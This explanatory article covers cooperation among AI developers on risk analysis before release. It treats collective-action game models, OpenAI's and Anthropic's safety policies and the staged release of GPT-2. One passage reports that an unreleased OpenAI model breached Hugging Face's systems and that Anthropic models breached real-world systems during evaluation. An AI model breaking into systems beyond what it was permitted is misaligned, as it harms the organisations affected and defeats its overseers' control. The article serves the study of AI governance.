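# Joint research and shared risk analysis among AI developers, and how they inform decisions to publish or deploy

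## Why one developer's release decision depends on the others

In joint research and shared risk analysis, AI developers study the dangers of a model or research result with others, before or after making it public. Their partners may be universities, government testing institutes, industry bodies or direct competitors. A small number of companies train the most capable systems, known as frontier models, and must decide whether to release each one, when, to whom and in what form. They mostly decide in private, based on their own tests. The case for doing some of this work jointly goes back at least to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written by three researchers then at OpenAI. The paper suggested that developers would make publication and deployment decisions that served society better if they analysed the risks of specific systems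 together.

### What a release decision covers

A developer can release its work in several ways. Publishing a paper gives others a method they can use to rebuild the result if they have enough computing power. A developer that offers access through a service keeps the model on its own computers, so it can monitor use, add filters and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Releasing the weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its output, is close to irreversible because anyone can copy them, run the model without filters and train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. A developer can also limit access to chosen users or release weaker versions first, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019.

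OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling its models' most dangerous abilities, covers more than public launches. OpenAI also assesses AI agents that only its own staff will use, if they are a substantial step up in capability. It reassesses an existing model when it plans to release the weights or let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). If outsiders will get the weights, OpenAI's testers are supposed to fine-tune the model themselves as part of the tests, because an attacker would.

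A risk analysis then covers what harm the release makes possible, how likely that harm is, and what the release adds to what people can already do. OpenAI's framework defines these fairly precisely. Harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. There must be an identifiable causal path from the model to the harm. Likelihood depends on who gets access and on safeguards such as trained refusals and usage monitoring.

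OpenAI measures what a release adds in two ways, one of which depends on other developers. To decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level of biological ability, it compares the help the model gives a novice with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. To decide whether the safeguards are good enough, its internal Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models already in use. The same model with the same safeguards could therefore in principle get a different verdict in March than in February because a competitor released a model in between.

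### What a developer cannot find out alone

The company that trains a model learns its capabilities well before anyone else. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a post of September 1, 2026, announced that the company's coming model Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A rival deciding that summer whether to release its own hacking-capable model needed this fact for its baseline, but could not have had it until OpenAI disclosed it. OpenAI has the same problem with its rivals' models. Its baseline review covers models that others have deployed and any public evidence of their safeguards, but not models that rivals have yet to deploy. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of November 30, 2026, the company's leaders complained that they were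 making consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs held to comparable standards.

A developer also has gaps in its knowledge of its own model. Askell and colleagues pointed out that neural networks are hard to interpret and that nobody can try every possible input, so a company may be overconfident and release something that does unintended harm. OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding better ways to draw abilities out of it. Outside researchers have found safety loopholes the companies had missed, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

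Sometimes the information a developer needs for a release decision comes from a competitor's bad experience. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic reported evidence that its own models had breached real-world systems during evaluation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The order of events does not prove that the first disclosure prompted the second, but a company that reads about a breach by a competitor's model has reason to check its own logs.

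A competitor can also undo a developer's caution. Suppose a developer holds back a model for three months to build filters against cyberattacks, and a competitor releases an equally able model with no filters in the second month. Attackers will use the competitor's model, so the rest of the delay protects hardly anyone. The delay may still help if the competitor withdraws its model or defenders use the time to fix their systems. But the cautious developer will have waited the full three months for a fraction of the benefit, and it could have predicted this at the start.

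### The collective action problem

Askell and colleagues focus on this last difficulty. If coming first is worth more than coming second, a company that cuts its safety spending to move faster improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's. The others then have a reason to cut too. Once they all have, they are in roughly the same places as before, but with riskier products. This is a collective action problem, in which all would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Cooperating here means only maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, so the companies can still compete over everything else.

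An example with invented numbers shows how one developer's release decision depends on another's, and what can change that. Developers A and B each have a model nearly ready. Each can test first, pooling its results with the other, or rush to release. The payoffs represent everything a developer cares about, including revenue and any harm it would regret. If both test first, each gets 10. If one rushes while the other tests, the one that rushes gets 12 and the other gets 4. If both rush, each gets 6.

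If B tests, A gets 10 by testing and 12 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 4 by testing and 6 by rushing. A therefore gets 2 more by rushing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both rush and each gets 6 instead of the 10 each would get if both tested.

Trust alone does not lead A to test. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B testing. Testing is then worth 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 6*p*, to A, and rushing is worth 12*p* + 6(1 − *p*), or 6 + 6*p*. Rushing is worth 2 more for every value of *p*, so A would rush even if it were certain that B would test.

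The 12 might fall to 9 if customers became wary of untested models or courts began to hold developers liable for accidents. Testing would still be worth 4 + 6*p*, but rushing would be worth only 6 + 3*p*, so A would do better to test whenever *p* is above two thirds. Joint testing would then be stable if each developer trusted the other enough. But both rushing would also be stable, so two developers who suspect each other would keep rushing.

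The result changes if a company that rushes while the other tests still gets 9, but a company that tests while the other rushes gets 7 instead of 4. This could happen if joint testing gave the slower company safety techniques for its next product. If *p* is the probability that B tests, testing is now worth 7 + 3*p* to A and rushing is worth 6 + 3*p*, so A should test whether or not it trusts B.

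| Change to the payoffs | A tests, B tests | A rushes, B tests | A tests, B rushes | A rushes, B rushes | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 | 4 | 6 | Always rush |
| Less advantage from rushing | 10 | 9 | 4 | 6 | Test if *p* is above 2/3 |
| Less advantage and less exposure | 10 | 9 | 7 | 6 | Always test |
| Less exposure only | 10 | 12 | 7 | 6 | Test only if *p* is below 1/3 |

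The bottom row shows the risk of changing only one of the two payoffs. If the payoff for testing alone rises but the payoff for rushing alone stays at 12, each developer wants to do the opposite of the other, so the more A trusts B to be careful, the more tempted A is to rush. Askell and colleagues note this kind of game as an exception to their general rule that trust promotes cooperation.

That rule depends on five factors, all of which appear in the example. High trust means a high *p*. Shared upside is the 10 that each developer gets when both cooperate, and raising it to 13 would give the same threshold of two thirds as lowering the 12 to 9. Low exposure means that a developer who cooperates alone, and gets the 4, does not lose much. Low advantage means that a developer who rushes alone, and gets the 12, does not gain much. Shared downside is how bad things are when nobody cooperates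 and each gets the 6. The worse that outcome looks, the stronger the reason to avoid it.

According to the paper, joint research helps with most of these factors. Safety solutions that everyone can use reduce both exposure and advantage. Knowing who is working on what makes expectations more stable, which builds trust. Analysing a particular system's risks together adds to the shared upside by improving release decisions. In the paper's account, there was little such collaboration in 2019 because research results are hard to separate from product plans, and because a system's dangers can make it awkward to show to others.

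The model assumes a meaningful advantage in being first, but Askell and colleagues concede that there may be none, since latecomers can learn from the leader's mistakes and often do better. It also treats safety effort as a yes-or-no choice, when in practice it is a matter of degree. A real company may neglect safety because it failed to foresee a problem, and its rivals may be unable to tell whether it is keeping to an agreement. However, the example has a single round, while real developers meet again with every new model and can reward or punish past conduct, which makes cooperation easier. Drug makers also gain from being early, yet they do not generally race each other to the bottom on safety. The explanation Askell and colleagues find most plausible is that regulation, liability and market pressure have already made carelessness expensive in that industry, which corresponds to lowering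 the 12 in the example.

### Safeguards that depend on a rival's conduct

Developers have written this dependence into their policies. In 2018, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. More recent clauses mostly deal with rivals who are less careful.

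OpenAI added a "Marginal risk" clause to its framework in April 2025. It covers the possibility that another developer will develop or release a system with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. That would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in the same area. It must first judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

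The announcement *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) begins its summary of the clause by saying that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system. Critics singled out that sentence, as Fortune (2025) reported. The conditions make the clause much narrower than the sentence suggests, but they do not fully answer the worry. If a rival has almost no safeguards, being more protective than that rival requires little, so the main limit is the judgement that overall risk will not rise, which OpenAI makes itself. A third company with the same clause could then lower its own safeguards in response to OpenAI's. Rigorous confirmation also requires facts about a competitor's model that other developers currently rarely have. The clause may be changed or dropped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported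 in August that a new framework was on the way, although OpenAI was still measuring Astra against the existing one in September.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Under its earlier policy, as summarised in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped this commitment. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take regardless of others from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and declines to commit to taking the second set alone. It attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others pressed on, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose the ability to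 do safety research. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was acting on a forecast about its rivals.

Some of Anthropic's promises to delay remained in version 3.1 that April, in an appendix on competitors. They cover "highly capable" models, which for now means those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches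 them. These promises don't cover the race that the collective action model describes, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In that case, if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that others pose the same risks anyway, it promises to publish what it knows about how its abilities and safeguards compare with theirs. If that justification plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

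According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders regarded the change as a broken commitment, and some concluded that no lab's safety promises could be relied on. Askell and colleagues warned that such distrust reinforces itself. But the example suggests that whether the old pledge was worth keeping depends on the payoffs. With the original numbers, a developer that promises to test no matter what lets its rival collect the payoff of 12 by rushing. Once the gain from rushing has fallen to 9, the same promise is valuable, because a rival that believes it does best by testing too. Anthropic's decision makes sense if the industry was in the first situation, but gave up something valuable if it was in the second. There is little evidence about which situation applied. OpenAI's leaders wrote in their November post that pausing the training and evaluation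 of their strongest models in September had come "at a real competitive cost", which suggests the first. But they had a reason to stress the cost, because they were also arguing for standards that would bind their competitors.

### Degrees of collaboration

Developers who want to get out of this position can cooperate to different degrees. The least demanding step is sharing information about flaws, threats or test results, with each company still making its own decisions. Developers can also test together, examining the same models or each other's, which directly addresses blind spots. They can agree on common standards for the evidence a release requires. This can reduce both the advantage of rushing and the exposure of careful developers, but only if someone checks that everyone complies. The most demanding step is deciding together whether to release, hold back or slow down. This addresses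 the central problem, but it also carries the greatest risk under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

The attempts made between 2019 and the end of 2026 cover all of these, and four questions help in comparing them. The first is who took part, because a rival, a university and a government institute have different access and different reasons to be candid. The second is what evidence they produced, which could range from a measured failure rate to a general assurance. The third is whether the work came before or after release. This matters a great deal when the weights are already public, and less when the developer can still change a service it runs itself. The fourth is whether the work changed the decision. A good answer needs some sign of a change, such as a later release date, fewer users, an added filter or a withheld model. This question is the hardest to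 settle because developers seldom publish what they would have done otherwise.

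## GPT-2: a staged release studied with four research partners

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, GPT-2 could continue in the same style for a page or more, although it sometimes repeated itself or described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people could use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. It published a paper and the smallest of four versions, but withheld the three larger ones, the training data and the training code.

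OpenAI expected others to rebuild the model. It hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first, and to give AI researchers more time to discuss the consequences. Withholding the model could therefore at most delay replication, and the value of the delay depended on what people learned during it. In February OpenAI had no real programme for such learning, though it promised to discuss the strategy publicly in six months and gave an email address.

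### The first objections

Some researchers dismissed the announcement as a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would one day need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. An alarming announcement can both attract attention and set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the intent but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted".

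The complaint about open science was stronger. VentureBeat reported critics' argument that the decision hurt scientists who lacked the resources to replicate the model. A large company or a government could train its own copy, while many university groups could not, so the policy most affected people who were more likely to study the model than to abuse it. OpenAI partly addressed the complaint in May by publishing roughly 250,000 sample texts for each model size and sampling setting, which let researchers study the full model's output without having the model.

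The two sides were closer than their argument suggested. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the site of the teaching organisation fast.ai, argued for release, but its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model, and thought that judging misuse required a team from several disciplines. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, but predicted that a copy would be online within months and conceded that some of the actors with the most to gain from misuse could afford to build their own. Zelikman also suggested giving the model to non-profit institutions under contract, for specific research.

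### Staged release and the partners

OpenAI did something close to that in May. It announced that it would release the versions one at a time, from smallest to largest, and meanwhile share the two largest with outside researchers. Askell and Brundage, two of the three authors of the paper on cooperation, helped write the announcement. The dates and sizes were as follows. (OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters and later revised the figures.)

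| Version (parameters) | Public release in 2019 | Share of full size | Credibility score out of 10, from Cornell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | 8% | – |
| 355 million | May | 23% | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 50% | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 100% | 6.91 |

OpenAI justified releasing the 355M version in May by saying that it was riskier than the smallest version but much less risky than the full model, and that many actors could already train a similar one.

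By August there were four partners, each with its own question, as OpenAI described them that month:

- Cornell University studied how readily people believe disinformation that a language model has written.
- The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC), at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, studied how extremists could misuse the model.
- The University of Oregon worked on "bias probes", tests for prejudice in the model's output.
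- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after someone had fine-tuned the model on a specialised subject.

No rival developer was among them. OpenAI did talk to competitors, but about their own copies of the model.

The partners worked under a non-commercial legal agreement, which OpenAI published so that other organisations could reuse it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), OpenAI's main account of the process, set out the terms. A partner had to give OpenAI 30 days to review a manuscript, and OpenAI could block publication on safety grounds. Such a clause makes sense when a partner is working out how to produce terrorist propaganda, but it also gave OpenAI a veto over research that was supposed to inform its own decision. The veto did not stop Cornell and CTEC from publishing findings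 that gave reasons for concern. However, a partner that wants continued access may still soften its conclusions without anybody invoking a clause. Stanford's *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing it by sharing unflattering results. Developers still give selected outsiders early access on conditions, as Anthropic did in 2026 with its model Claude Mythos Preview.

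### What OpenAI knew in August

Cornell's first result came from a survey of about 500 people. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain gave the public version of GPT-2 the first two paragraphs of a New York Times report on a North Korean cargo ship that the United States had seized. They generated 20 continuations and picked the three most convincing. Each participant read the two real paragraphs, followed by either one of these three texts or the rest of the real article. The best-rated GPT-2 text seemed credible to 72% of its readers and the worst-rated to 58%, compared with 83% for the real article. Majalla's *Not Your Father's Bots*, a reprint of the researchers' article in Foreign Affairs, gives these figures.

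The design reasonably imitated a real disinformation operation, in which a person would write the false opening and discard the bad drafts. The 72% figure therefore measures a person and a model working together, with the person discarding 17 out of 20 texts. It is weak evidence of what the model could do unattended and in bulk, which was much of what OpenAI had feared in February.

In August, OpenAI wrote that Cornell's result and research on Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute and the University of Washington, made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". It released the 774M version in the same post. It had seen no malicious use so far, but had seen useful applications such as code completion and grammar help. It planned to release the full model "in a few months", but said a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M version could change this.

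### Copies by outsiders

OpenAI said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 since February. Some other developers also held back their larger models. Hugging Face decided in May not to release a large version of its conversational model, the Allen Institute and the University of Washington withheld the large versions of Grover, and the startup AI21 Labs released only a 345M-parameter version of its text generator.

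Connor Leahy, a programmer, trained a copy of the full-size model in about a week on cloud hardware, as *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes. Leahy planned to publish the copy but then decided not to, and users of the forum LessWrong discussed the decision under the title *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. The copy was imperfect, but Leahy reasoned in an *Addendum* that somebody could use it to produce a better model at a much lower computing cost.

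Two master's students at Brown University came to the opposite conclusion later in August. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) reports that the students had no previous experience in language modelling. They adapted Grover's code, rebuilt the training data from links on Reddit, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing provided by Google. On most datasets their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's. They released the weights. They argued that so many interested parties could do the same that OpenAI's delay held back few of them, and that researchers needed large models to build detectors for machine-written text. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

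Leahy and the Brown students faced almost the same choice, and the students were less cautious. Leahy's restraint and OpenAI's protected the public until the students released their model at the end of August, but hardly at all afterwards. For the last two months or so of the staged release, anyone could download a model of roughly GPT-2's full size and quality from Brown.

Replication does not make the whole delay worthless, because the $50,000 and the technical work it took were beyond most spammers. For about six months, people without that money and skill had no public model of that size. Nobody knows what the delay prevented in that time. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that staged release had not been particularly useful in this case because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent for later projects.

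### The November decision

OpenAI released the full model in November. By then Cornell had compared the three larger versions on a credibility score from 1 to 10 (see the table above). OpenAI wrote that these scores made it "more inclined to release the 1.5B model", because the increase from the 774M version seemed small. This is the clearest evidence that a partner's work affected the decision.

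Roughly doubling the model's size from 355M to 774M parameters raised its credibility score by 0.65. Roughly doubling it again to 1.5B raised the score by 0.19, less than a third as much. If the harm from GPT-2 depended mainly on how believable its texts were, releasing the full model would add little harm, because the 774M version was already public.

But OpenAI was comparing the full model with a version it had released three months earlier. The full model scored 0.84 higher than the 355M version. A developer that always compares its next model with its last release can reach a large total increase through small steps that each look harmless. The flattening could also come from the measure. If readers somewhat doubt even genuine news, a better model has little room to raise its score, even if it has become much more useful to a propagandist.

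Perceived credibility is also only loosely connected to misuse. It doesn't measure how cheaply someone can produce texts in bulk or how well they can steer them towards a message. In Cornell's first survey, about a quarter of the people who read the real article said they would share it on social media, and the figure for the least credible GPT-2 text was statistically indistinguishable. Sharing is closer to the actual harm than belief is, and it did not follow the credibility ratings. *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) found that people largely could not tell GPT-2's stories from human ones, but that reading them did little to change views on policy. That further weakens the link between credibility and harm, though it doesn't show that the texts were harmless. As the Cornell researchers pointed out in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the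 New York Times*, Russia's Internet Research Agency had aimed to entrench existing attitudes in 2016, not to change them. Other campaigns produce so much noise that people stop listening.

CTEC's result weighed against release. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 models on four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and showed that the models could then write synthetic propaganda for each. Releasing the weights makes this kind of fine-tuning possible. OpenAI reported the finding but released the weights without explaining why the finding mattered less than the credibility scores. One possible reason is that extremists could already fine-tune the 774M version or the copy from Brown.

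The best detection rate came from OpenAI's own staff, who fine-tuned RoBERTa, an existing language model, to distinguish the full GPT-2's output from the web pages in its training data. The detector caught about 95% of GPT-2's text. OpenAI did not consider this enough for a detector working alone, and in August it had estimated that a deployed system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. Suppose a website checks a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It catches 9,500 of the machine-written posts and wrongly flags 49,500 human ones, so more than four in five of the posts it flags are human-written. At 99.9% it catches 9,990 and wrongly flags 990. OpenAI published its detector along with the model to help other researchers, but acknowledged that adversaries could use it to practise evading detection.

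Solaiman and colleagues reported no results in November from two of the four partners, Oregon and Texas, so those partnerships played no visible part in the decision. Texas was studying whether detection still works after a model is fine-tuned, an important question now that anyone could fine-tune GPT-2's weights. In place of Oregon's probes, OpenAI examined some of GPT-2's gender, racial and religious biases itself, and said that its checks were not comprehensive.

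It is hard to say what result would have stopped the release, because OpenAI never published a threshold. It released a larger model in August, when the evidence had made it more cautious, and the full model in November, when the evidence had reassured it. If the credibility score had risen by another 0.65, the full model would have scored about 7.4, but withholding OpenAI's version would still have achieved little because the Brown copy was already public. OpenAI might have decided differently if someone had discovered a disinformation campaign that used the 774M version. It found no strong evidence of misuse, but it admitted that it could not be aware of all threats, and a competent operation would try to stay hidden.

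Another, simpler objection by November was that other developers had released larger models since August. OpenAI replied that it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a test case of a complete staged release, which would make the last step mainly a demonstration.

### What worked and what did not

Solaiman and colleagues judged both staged release and the partnerships worth repeating. The partners had measured some threats that were previously speculative, and the delays between versions had left time to watch how people used the smaller models. The report described the negotiation of the agreements as "extensive" but did not say how long it took. Time for the research seems to have been short, since half of the partners had no results in OpenAI's report six months after it announced the sharing scheme in May. Irene Solaiman, who had led the GPT-2 report, later wrote in *The Gradient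 of Generative AI Release* (2023) that substantial research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks or months and sometimes years.

Talking to other developers was harder than working with universities. OpenAI said these conversations required candour about proprietary systems, and that it was often unclear whom to contact at another organisation or how to discuss unreleased research. The Brown team also tried several times, without success, to reach the researchers who built GPT-2 with questions about the model and its evaluation. OpenAI brought its experience to a project on publication norms at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together.

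People who worked on the release have since disagreed about it, as have others. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) reports that Clark, who had moved to Anthropic, compared it in 2024 to betting on a market, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. OpenAI was harsher in 2025. In a passage quoted in Zvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company gave GPT-2 as an example of treating AI systems with caution "disproportionate to their apparent power", and contrasted this with its present practice of learning from each system in use. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brundage, by then a former employee, accused OpenAI of rewriting history. OpenAI's description fits February 2019, when the company withheld the model and had no schedule for releasing it. But from May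 onwards it released one version after another and studied how people used each, which is close to the practice it now recommends.

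## Shared rules for publishing research and deploying language models, 2019 to 2023

OpenAI set its own rules for releasing GPT-2, and the groups that built similar models set theirs. Over the next four years, developers and others tried three times to write shared rules, none of them binding. The Partnership on AI, whose members include developers, civil society groups and media organisations, issued recommendations for publishing research in 2021 and guidance for deploying models in 2023. In 2022 Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all offered language models as a service, published a joint statement.

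### The dispute over openness

Anyone writing publication rules first had to decide whether withholding research protects people. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) pointed out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that those who doubted that it does mostly argued by analogy with computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually warns its maker, waits a few weeks and then publishes. This works because attackers could well find the flaw themselves, the maker can usually fix it quickly, and automatic updates carry the fix to users. Rowan Zellers, who worked on the fake-news generator Grover, defended publishing it on similar grounds, arguing that malicious actors could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the attack.

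Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay, arguing that language models of this kind were not dangerous. When Salesforce released its own model, he accepted that there were dangers but argued that they required more openness, so that researchers could build defences. He reached the same conclusion from opposite premises, which is a reason to examine his argument more closely.

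Shevlane and Dafoe assessed publications by asking whether each adds more to what attackers can do or to what defenders can do. Attackers gain most if they are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, which they called the "Goldilocks zone". The idea in a paper helps capable groups that had nearly found it themselves, the code helps less skilled ones, and the trained weights help those who cannot afford the training. Defenders gain only if the publication tells them something new, a fix exists, and the fix can spread easily.

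In many fields, a weakness is hard to fix once it has been disclosed. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that misuse of AI would often be closer to the lock problem than to a software flaw that can be patched. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no update can change. Software that detects fake speech might help, but someone would have to run it on everyone's calls. The companies best placed to defend against misuse, such as Facebook, also employ many AI researchers, so they might well have made the same discoveries without reading about them.

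They tentatively concluded that publishing does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They reasoned from examples without measuring anything, and they deliberately left out the other benefits of openness, such as faster science and letting outsiders see what the labs are working on. Their argument therefore supports reviewing risky papers case by case, but not a general rule of secrecy.

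They also rejected the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same result. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice if the field follows it, but a researcher who withholds a paper alone may lose the credit without protecting anyone. OpenAI's restraint with GPT-2 similarly achieved little once the Brown students had published their copy. This collective action problem is the best argument for a shared norm.

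### The six recommendations of 2021

The Partnership on AI published *Managing the Risks of AI Research* on May 6, 2021, after two years of workshops. Rosie Campbell, on the Partnership's staff, led the writing. The main contributors included people from Google, Lancaster University, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the journal Nature Machine Intelligence. Others at OpenAI, DeepMind, Facebook and Microsoft gave feedback. They all took part as individuals, without committing their companies to anything, and the Partnership stated that the text did not represent the views of any member.

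The first two recommendations are for individual researchers, the next two for leaders of research groups, and the last two for conferences and journals. The Partnership held that the responsible course for most research is to publish it as widely as possible, and that delay or redaction should be rare.

To see what the recommendations require, suppose a university team has an idea for cloning a voice from three seconds of speech, when existing methods need several minutes. The method would help people who are losing their ability to speak, but also fraudsters.

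- **Early review (recommendation 3).** The head of the lab raises the possibility of misuse when the team first proposes the project, and perhaps invites a fraud specialist from a bank. The team might decide that its software will clone only speakers who read out a sentence giving consent. The change is cheap because nobody has written any code yet.
- **Open discussion (recommendation 2).** The team presents the project at a seminar and asks colleagues how they would abuse it. A doctoral student points out that a voicemail greeting is long enough to clone.
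- **Credit for finding risks (recommendation 4).** The head of the lab praises the student for this. Researchers otherwise have reasons to keep quiet, since they may fear losing funding, having a paper rejected, or seeing a rival publish first while a review drags on.
- **Disclosure in the paper (recommendation 1).** The authors state what is new and what it is for. They discuss the harm that their own method adds, and cite other work for the general dangers of fake audio. They also report the computing power used. If one graphics card was enough, readers learn that a small gang could repeat the work.
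- **Peer review (recommendation 5).** Reviewers judge how seriously the authors have thought about consequences, much as they judge how well the authors know the earlier literature. They do not judge whether the method is too dangerous to publish.
- **Separate risk review (recommendation 6).** A panel from several disciplines decides that. It could accept the paper with some details removed, ask for a staged release, or limit the code to vetted researchers. It should not rely only on the authors' account of the risks, because authors would then learn to leave out the worst ones.

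Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning favours limiting access to the voice paper's code. That would hinder fraudsters who can run a program but could not rebuild it from a description, while speech researchers could still examine the method. But the Partnership did not say how much risk justifies such a limit. It proposed that the field might one day sort research into risk levels, as biologists do, and listed features that should count towards a higher level. The voice paper has at least two of them, because it makes impersonation possible on a much larger scale.

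The panel also reviews the work very late. If the team posts its paper and code online when it submits to the conference, the panel will be ruling on work that is already public. The Partnership acknowledged that AI research sometimes bypasses peer review, and then only the first four recommendations apply. Even an official panel may have little power. The US advisory board on biosecurity once recommended redacting some research but reversed itself after the researchers submitted a revised manuscript, so nobody found out whether they would have complied.

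### What conferences changed

The clearest changes to decisions came from a conference, before the Partnership's recommendations. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work. Reviewers could also flag a paper on ethical grounds. The organisers sent 13 papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers, then rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed a problematic dataset, as Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) recount in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*. Thirteen papers is a tiny number for a conference of that size.

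The statements seem to have achieved less. According to *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), an analysis of all the NeurIPS statements from 2020, authors tended to discuss the benefits of their work more than the harms. NeurIPS replaced the requirement with a checklist for 2021. Researchers may also be poor at identifying the risks of their work. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British funding experiment in which nanoscientists had to list the risks of their projects, including risks to society. None addressed future effects on society, and most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety.

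In a much larger study, *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found that reviewers had flagged 2,498 of 47,893 submissions to the conference ICLR for ethics review. They then traced 446 rejected or withdrawn papers to a later public version. In 217 of these, the authors had changed nothing related to the concern, and in 153 they had mainly changed the wording. Only 76, or 17%, had changed their methods or procedures. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection.

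The figure of 17% could be wrong in either direction. Some of the 76 teams may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons, and the study misses projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. It also leaves out flagged papers that ICLR accepted, where reviewers had the most leverage. Many of the flags concerned fairness, privacy or consent rather than the danger that someone will misuse a method. Still, the result is evidence against relying on review at the end, when authors have finished the work and can submit it elsewhere. Nishi and colleagues propose requiring authors to disclose earlier flags when they resubmit.

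Security conferences have gone further towards the Partnership's sixth recommendation. According to *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), some have standing ethics committees for flagged papers and reserve the right to reject them, and some have instead published a controversial paper with a statement on its first page. The networking conference SIGCOMM did this in 2015 with a study that had tested internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people without their knowledge. That dispute was about how the researchers had treated people, which a committee can learn from the paper, but it is harder to predict how others will use a published method.

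### Rules for deployment in 2022 and 2023

Academic reviewers have no say over a company's product, so rules for deployment had to be directed at the companies themselves. On June 2, 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs published *Joint recommendation for language model deployment*, which contains three principles for companies that provide these models. The first is to prohibit misuse such as spam and fraud, and to enforce the ban with content filters, limits on use, monitoring, and approval of customers' applications before they go live. The second is to reduce unintended harm by evaluating the model, training it to behave better and documenting its remaining weaknesses. The third is to collaborate, including by seeking broad input and publishing lessons about safety and misuse.

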